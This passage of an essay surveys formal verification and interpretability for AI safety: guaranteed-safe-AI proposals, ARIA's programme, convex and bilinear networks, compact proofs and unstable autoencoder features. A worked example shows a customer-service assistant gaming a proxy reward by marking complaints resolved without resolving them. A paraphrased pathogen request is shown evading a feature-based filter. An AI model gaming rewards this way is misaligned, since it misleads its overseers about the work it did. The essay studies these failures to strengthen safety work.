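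A proof about the closed loop, meaning the controller and its surroundings together, therefore needs more than a verified network. It needs a set of starting states, a model of how each action changes the state, limits on disturbances and sensing errors, and a bound on the controller's output for every observation that could arise. It also needs an argument that covers all later times, such as a set of states that the system never leaves or a Lyapunov function.

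Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a model of the world, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, not what the outputs bring about. They also show how uncertainty about the model accumulates over successive steps. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, given that it has been right so far, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, which a robot acting ten times a second takes in under two minutes. For the same robot, a 99% guarantee for one hour would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.0000003.

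Designers can limit this decay by deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. They can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup when they don't match. The cart's monitor would have to detect the wet floor while the cart still had room to stop.

Not every component needs a formal definition of correctness. Nobody can write down what it means for a camera system to recognise every pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest dividing such a system-level goal into contracts between components. One contract might be that the sensor's error never exceeds 1 metre. The proof about the cart can rely on that contract even if only testing supports it, but the complete argument is then no stronger than the tests.

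### A correct bound on the wrong score

Suppose a reward model rates a customer-service assistant on two features, the share $c$ of complaints that it marks as resolved and the share $s$ that it really resolves. In every training example the two shares are equal, and people rate each example by $s$. The scores $c$, $s$ and every weighted average of them then fit the ratings perfectly. With a small penalty on the weights, exact training selects something very close to the equal average,

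$$R = \frac{c + s}{2}.$$

This model is trivial to verify because it is linear. Its highest value is exactly 1, and a solver can prove that an assistant that resolves nothing never scores above 0.5. But an assistant that marks every complaint as resolved and resolves none scores 0.5, the same as one that honestly resolves half of them. Marking takes no effort, so training against $R$ will teach the assistant to mark everything. The bound of 0.5 is correct but doesn't help, because the true value of that behaviour is zero.

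To draw conclusions about the true value $V$ from the score $R$, we need a limit on the difference between them. If they differ by at most $e$ for every permitted behaviour, then the true value of the highest-scoring behaviour is at most $2e$ below that of the best one. Here $e$ is 0.5, so the guarantee allows a loss of 1, which is the whole range. Comparisons in which $c$ and $s$ differ would reduce $e$, but no number of further examples with equal shares would.

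Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both halves of this problem. Even unlimited data from most sources doesn't identify a unique reward function. And a measure that tracks what people want under normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises it (Goodhart's law). They suggest specifications that a system can satisfy completely, leaving nothing further to optimise, and conditions that are stricter than safety requires. The cart's stopping rule has both features. It is much harder to think of such a rule for "give helpful advice".

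### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers may miss failures that a determined adversary later finds. They make a comparison with bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. They credit the improvement to better theory.

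The comparison with engineering supports modelling more than proof, because engineers still end up with an estimate after they calculate loads, add generous safety factors and learn from past collapses.

Critics of the proposal focus on the world model. A proof about symbols applies to a physical system only as far as the symbols describe that system. Proving that a spacecraft's landing software has no bugs of a certain kind doesn't prove that the spacecraft will land. The most worrying AI risks involve human bodies, minds and societies, for which nobody has accurate enough models or the measurements to set them up. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI system that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares a demand of this kind to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

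Critics also point out that a proof applies to a design, so somebody has to check that the machine in use, or the model behind an internet service, matches that design. This would require continuing inspections, which companies may refuse.

Proponents reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. The model can also leave human behaviour open, so that the system must be safe for every possibility in a broad set. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and writing those beliefs down at least lets other people challenge them. This last reply seems right, but it supports making assumptions explicit without justifying any particular level of confidence in the result.

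Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. I'd be wary of that inference on its own, because a plan needs only one route that works and can change along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route.

Some also reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. The same argument is made for convex networks. It works for properties of the system itself, but critics answer that it doesn't extend to the system's effects on everything else. A programmer may prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires, but proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server would require a model of that server.

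### Guarantee programmes in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this agenda since 2024, but it cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Some critics had predicted that AI would help with formal methods too late to matter. That now looks too pessimistic about writing proofs, though the critics considered other obstacles more important.

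The programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement less likely and shifts the focus to making society more resilient. The £18 million once meant for machine learning now goes to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. The programme ends in late 2027.

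Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where the environment is mostly software and can be modelled accurately. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Later applications may include physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and ARIA wants a certificate that covers the combination.

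### Small components and what would settle the matter

Both sides have a use for small verified components. Dalrymple and colleagues say that verified sensors, location limits on AI hardware and remote off-switches would be useful early products even if the larger plan failed, and that engineers could combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes another way to produce a verified component. Software extracts the algorithm that a network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code, and proves the code correct for all inputs. The talk's example is a network that adds numbers. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly welcomes AI tools that produce verified software, but says they cannot replace work on AI safety.

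A convex head or a projection layer fits either view because it comes with a precise contract. The head's decision stays the same if the features move by less than 0.2, and the layer keeps each action within set limits. A complete argument also needs contracts stating that the encoder keeps the features from moving by 0.2 or more, that the model of the surroundings is accurate, and that the limits capture what people care about. The disagreement is over whether anyone can establish these other contracts.

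Most critics already accept that verified software can work, so a verified firewall would not settle this question. A stronger test would be a physical system with a large learned component, working among people who are free to behave unpredictably. Before deployment, its developers would publish a limit on its failure rate and all their assumptions. Outsiders would check that the deployed machines matched the proof, then try to make them fail. The limit should be modest enough to test. For example, 100 machines running for about 300 hours each without a failure would support a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours at 95% confidence. If the system passed, and passed again in new surroundings without years of fresh modelling, critics would have good reason to reconsider.

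Proponents should reconsider if such systems keep failing for reasons their models don't cover, and if each correction makes the model too large to verify. A single such failure would be weaker evidence, since it might come from a missing assumption that the developers could easily add.

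## Whether solvable components are easier to understand

Being able to find a component's optimum is different from being able to say what the component computes, although some supporters of convex training say that it makes networks easier both to optimise and to interpret. A solver can find the exact minimum of an ICNN with thousands of units, and certify it with a list of multipliers, even if nobody can describe the function in words. Conversely, a network that adds up $|x_u - x_v|$ over the edges of a graph can be described in one sentence, but finding its maximum over a box is NP-hard.

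### A trained network as a short list of features

The interpretability claim rests on the form of the convex training program. *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* (Zeger and Pilanci, 2026) describes it as a sparse linear model over a dictionary, which is a fixed list of candidate features. In ordinary training, the features change with the weights, but in the convex program the training inputs determine them before the targets are used. Training only chooses the coefficients, and a penalty sets most of them to zero.

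The dictionary is simplest when the input is a single number and the units' constants are not penalised. Each training point $x_j$ then supplies two features, $\max(0,\, x - x_j)$ and $\max(0,\, x_j - x)$, both with a kink at that point. Training minimises half the squared error plus $\beta$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is a standard statistical method called the Lasso.

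Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the targets are 0, 0, 0.9 and 3.1, and $\beta = 0.1$. Two of the eight features are zero at every training point, which leaves six. The solution uses two of those, each with a coefficient of 1:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x - 1) + \max(0,\, x - 2).$$

The outputs at the training points are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the errors are 0, 0, −0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying each feature's values by the errors and adding the results gives a total for that feature. The solution is optimal if no total exceeds 0.1 in size and the totals for the selected features are exactly 0.1. The kink at 1 has values 0, 0, 1 and 2, so its total is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. The total for the kink at 2 is also 0.1, and the totals for the other four features are 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, so the solution is optimal.

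This network is easy to read. Its score is flat for inputs up to 1, rises with a slope of 1 between 1 and 2, and has a slope of 2 after that.

The features are harder to picture when the input has more dimensions. In two dimensions, each feature measures how far an input lies beyond a line through two training points. In $d$ dimensions, the line becomes a hyperplane through $d$ training points. (This dictionary of features gives an exact solution if the penalty on the weights uses the $\ell_1$ norm, and a nearly optimal one for ordinary weight decay.) For a head on Llama-3.1-8B, a single feature would be the distance from a hyperplane through 4,096 training examples. That definition is precise, but a developer couldn't tell from it what the feature responds to.

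In Zeger and Pilanci's most readable example, a network trained on 2,393 heart-monitor readings predicts the next voltage from only the previous three. It applies different linear rules in different regions of its input space, so it can treat spikes differently from the resting signal, which a single linear model can't do. Convex training also gave lower training and test error than SGD in this example, which is evidence about optimisation rather than readability.

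### Optimal networks that disagree

The example above has another optimal solution, with one unit instead of two:

$$g(x) = 2\max(0,\, x - 1.5).$$

The network $g$ also outputs 0, 0, 1 and 3 at the training points, and the total size of its coefficients is also 2, so it has the same objective value as $f$. We can get $g$ from $f$ by merging the two units, as in the derivation of the convex program. But the networks differ between the training points. At 1.5, $f$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 0. Someone who reads $f$ will conclude that the score starts to rise at 1, while someone who reads $g$ will conclude that it starts to rise at 1.5.

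With squared error, all optimal networks give the same outputs on the training data, so they can disagree only on other inputs. Zeger and Pilanci describe an algorithm that removes redundant units from an optimal solution until it reaches the smallest possible width. The resulting network is the one to read for a short description, but it may be no more accurate than the others between the data points.

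How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to explain. Both formulas describe their own networks correctly, but neither shows that the selected features are the ones that matter in the world. In the customer-service example, the shares of complaints marked as resolved ($c$) and really resolved ($s$) were always equal in training, so a solver with a Lasso penalty might return $c$ alone. It would be a mistake to conclude that people care about whether complaints are marked as resolved. But a developer who read the formula would see at once that the model rewards marking them, which the correct bound on the score did not reveal.

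### Reading a layer from its weights

A different design gets its readability from algebra instead of exact training. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that replace the ReLU with multiplication. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. Every output of the layer is then a quadratic form,

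$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix, the $q_i$ are its eigenvectors (perpendicular directions of length 1) and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Each direction contributes separately, and its eigenvalue shows how strongly it raises or lowers the output. Finding them requires only the weights, with no data.

Take the machine from earlier whose detector should flag settings where both dials are on the same side of zero. No convex score can do this, but one bilinear unit with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$ can, because its output is $x_1x_2$. Splitting the product equally between the two off-diagonal entries gives

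$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue ½, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −½. The output is therefore

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The first term rewards agreement between the dials and the second penalises disagreement. Doubling $w$ and halving $v$ would change the weights but not $Q$, so this interpretation doesn't depend on how the network stores the function.

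Some verification questions can be answered with the same decomposition. On a Euclidean ball around the origin, the highest output is the largest eigenvalue times the squared radius, if that eigenvalue is positive. For the dials, the highest output on the unit disc is ½. On a box, finding the maximum is NP-hard again, since $\sum (x_u - x_v)^2$ over the edges of a graph is a quadratic form whose maximum gives the size of the graph's largest cut. Training a bilinear layer is also a non-convex problem, so it is not guaranteed to find optimal weights.

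Pearce and colleagues first trained small bilinear networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing. For each digit, only a few eigenvalues were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, such as the top bar of a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Separate training runs gave similar leading eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction). In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, which revealed overfitting.

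Another test had a known answer. The network had learned to label images by their similarity to one picture of a 1, or to its negative. One large eigenvector showed that picture. Earlier researchers had solved the same puzzle on an ordinary network, but they needed the data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear network on the task because their method doesn't work on the original architecture.

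For language models, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a short list of active features. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a feature for "not good" that behaves like a logical AND, becoming active only when the features for a negation and a negative word are both active. Two eigenvectors reproduced its activity with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, but in models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. The result depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although standard measures of its quality barely changed.

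The bilinear models performed slightly worse. With equal training data, the bilinear version of the story model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, an activation common in current language models. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the non-linear part of its activation. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same extra training without the conversion.

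Later researchers extended the idea to attention. According to *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), transformers built from bilinear layers and bilinear attention perform comparably to standard ones. But depth makes them harder to read, because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so ten in a row give degree 1,024. The paper notes that the full table of coefficients can be impractical to write out for deep networks. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) apply the same algebra to the autoencoders, so that researchers can read the shape of a curved family of features from the weights alone. The field is still small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including the paper by Pearce and colleagues.

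### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that understanding a network should make it possible to prove something about it with less computation. This is a stricter standard than believing an explanation because the pictures look right. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They found that each network works by attending exponentially more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to.

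A proof here is a calculation that guarantees a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The simplest one runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, a convexity argument shows that it is also right on sequences that mix them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Still shorter proofs use details of the mechanism, for example that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence.

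| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The averaging step shows how understanding a function can tighten a bound without extra computation. Suppose we want the minimum of $y + (-y + z)$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two terms separately gives a bound of 0 − 10 = −10. If we know that the second term depends mostly on $y$, we can move its average over $z$, which is $-y + 0.5$, into the first term. The separate minima are then 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to the true minimum of 0.

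The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, and for a given length, the bound tended to be tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely. The main obstacle was small errors that the explanation didn't cover. A proof has to assume that such errors combine in the worst way, and after several matrix multiplications this can make the bound useless. Products of Lipschitz constants are loose for the same reason.

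Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between rival explanations. Each of their 100 networks takes two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and outputs the result of applying one after the other. A program builds an idealised network from an explanation, finds its margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network is certainly right wherever the margin exceeds that bound.

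With the researchers' own explanation, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It proved nothing for about half of the networks, and when the researchers inspected those, they found that many did not work as the explanation described. With an earlier explanation, the program could not prove accuracy above 0% for any of the 100. Experiments that altered parts of the networks had not exposed the gaps in that earlier explanation, and they gave similar results even on a network for which it couldn't be true. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because a partly correct explanation may also yield no bound.

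Both sets of networks are tiny. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a ReLU layer in transformers that add numbers modulo 59. It showed that the layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve, and bounded the error without testing every input.

Writing such proofs by hand for every model is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how software could build them from a crosscoder, an autoencoder that describes many layers with one list of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds are informative within a single layer but vacuous for the whole model.

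Even very small networks can be hard to explain fully. *AlgZoo* describes a set of test cases from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. That was enough to design a better network by hand, but not to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does. By comparison, a single hidden unit in a head on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights.

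ARC no longer requires its explanations of networks to be understandable to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* seeks explanations that an algorithm can use, which may be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success, a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network and is more accurate than sampling. The method covers wide networks with random weights and still has to be extended to trained ones. If it is, a developer could have reliable estimates about a component without anyone understanding how it works.

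### Readable heads on unreadable features

Critics can still object that a readable head moves the problem of interpretation to the earlier layers. A linear head might give a weight of 2 to feature 1,307 and −1 to feature 88, and a COALA head might use a sparse set of units, but we can't interpret either head until we know what those features and units respond to.

Sparse autoencoders are the usual way to name features, but the names can be unstable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested autoencoders and similar tools on five families of language models. They paraphrased sentences and measured how many of the 20 most active features stayed the same, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Under the most disruptive changes they found, average overlap was 0.37 to 0.79 when one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.13 to 0.54 when the whole sentence was rephrased,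 depending on the model and the tool. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen culture activated features for pathogens, but a slightly reworded version activated features for workplace culture. A safety filter using those features would have let the second version through, even if its weights were perfectly readable.

Part of the change came from the language models. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so an accurate description of it should change too. To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between each stand-in and the computation it replaces. Retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder with that bound in the objective cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20 under paraphrase.

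A linear head can still reduce the work of interpreting features, because its score is an exact sum of contributions. If three features account for most of a suspicious score, an investigator can study those three instead of all 4,096, though they still have to be interpreted. Developers could also build the encoder from bilinear layers, with what seems to be a modest loss in performance. But Pearce and colleagues still needed autoencoder features to read their deeper models, so a bilinear encoder doesn't yet remove the dependence on unstable feature names. The objection is weakest where the inputs already have meanings, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a wall. A sparse convex model of those quantities can be readable from end to end.

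### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A fair test of readability is whether the readable form predicts behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. The complete formula always passes because it is equivalent to the network. The test should therefore apply to the shortened description a person would use, such as the three largest terms or a sentence about each feature, and that description should be fixed before anyone sees the new inputs.

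Neither Pearce and colleagues' experiments nor Zeger and Pilanci's measured whether people could predict a network's outputs from its readable form, though some of the existing evidence comes close. Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to design patterns that, when added to images of digits, should make a network classify them as 3s. They did this without running the network, and the patterns caused more of these errors than shuffled versions did. The proofs by Wu and colleagues go further, since they cover every possible input.

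For a reward model, developers could train a convex head and an ordinary one to equal accuracy on the same frozen features. One group would get a short description of the convex head, another the best available description of the ordinary head, and a third only example scores. Each group would predict which of two new responses scores higher. The pairs should include paraphrases, cases where equally optimal heads disagree, and responses from a policy trained against the reward model. The convex head would count as easier to understand if its readers predicted the rankings better than both other groups.
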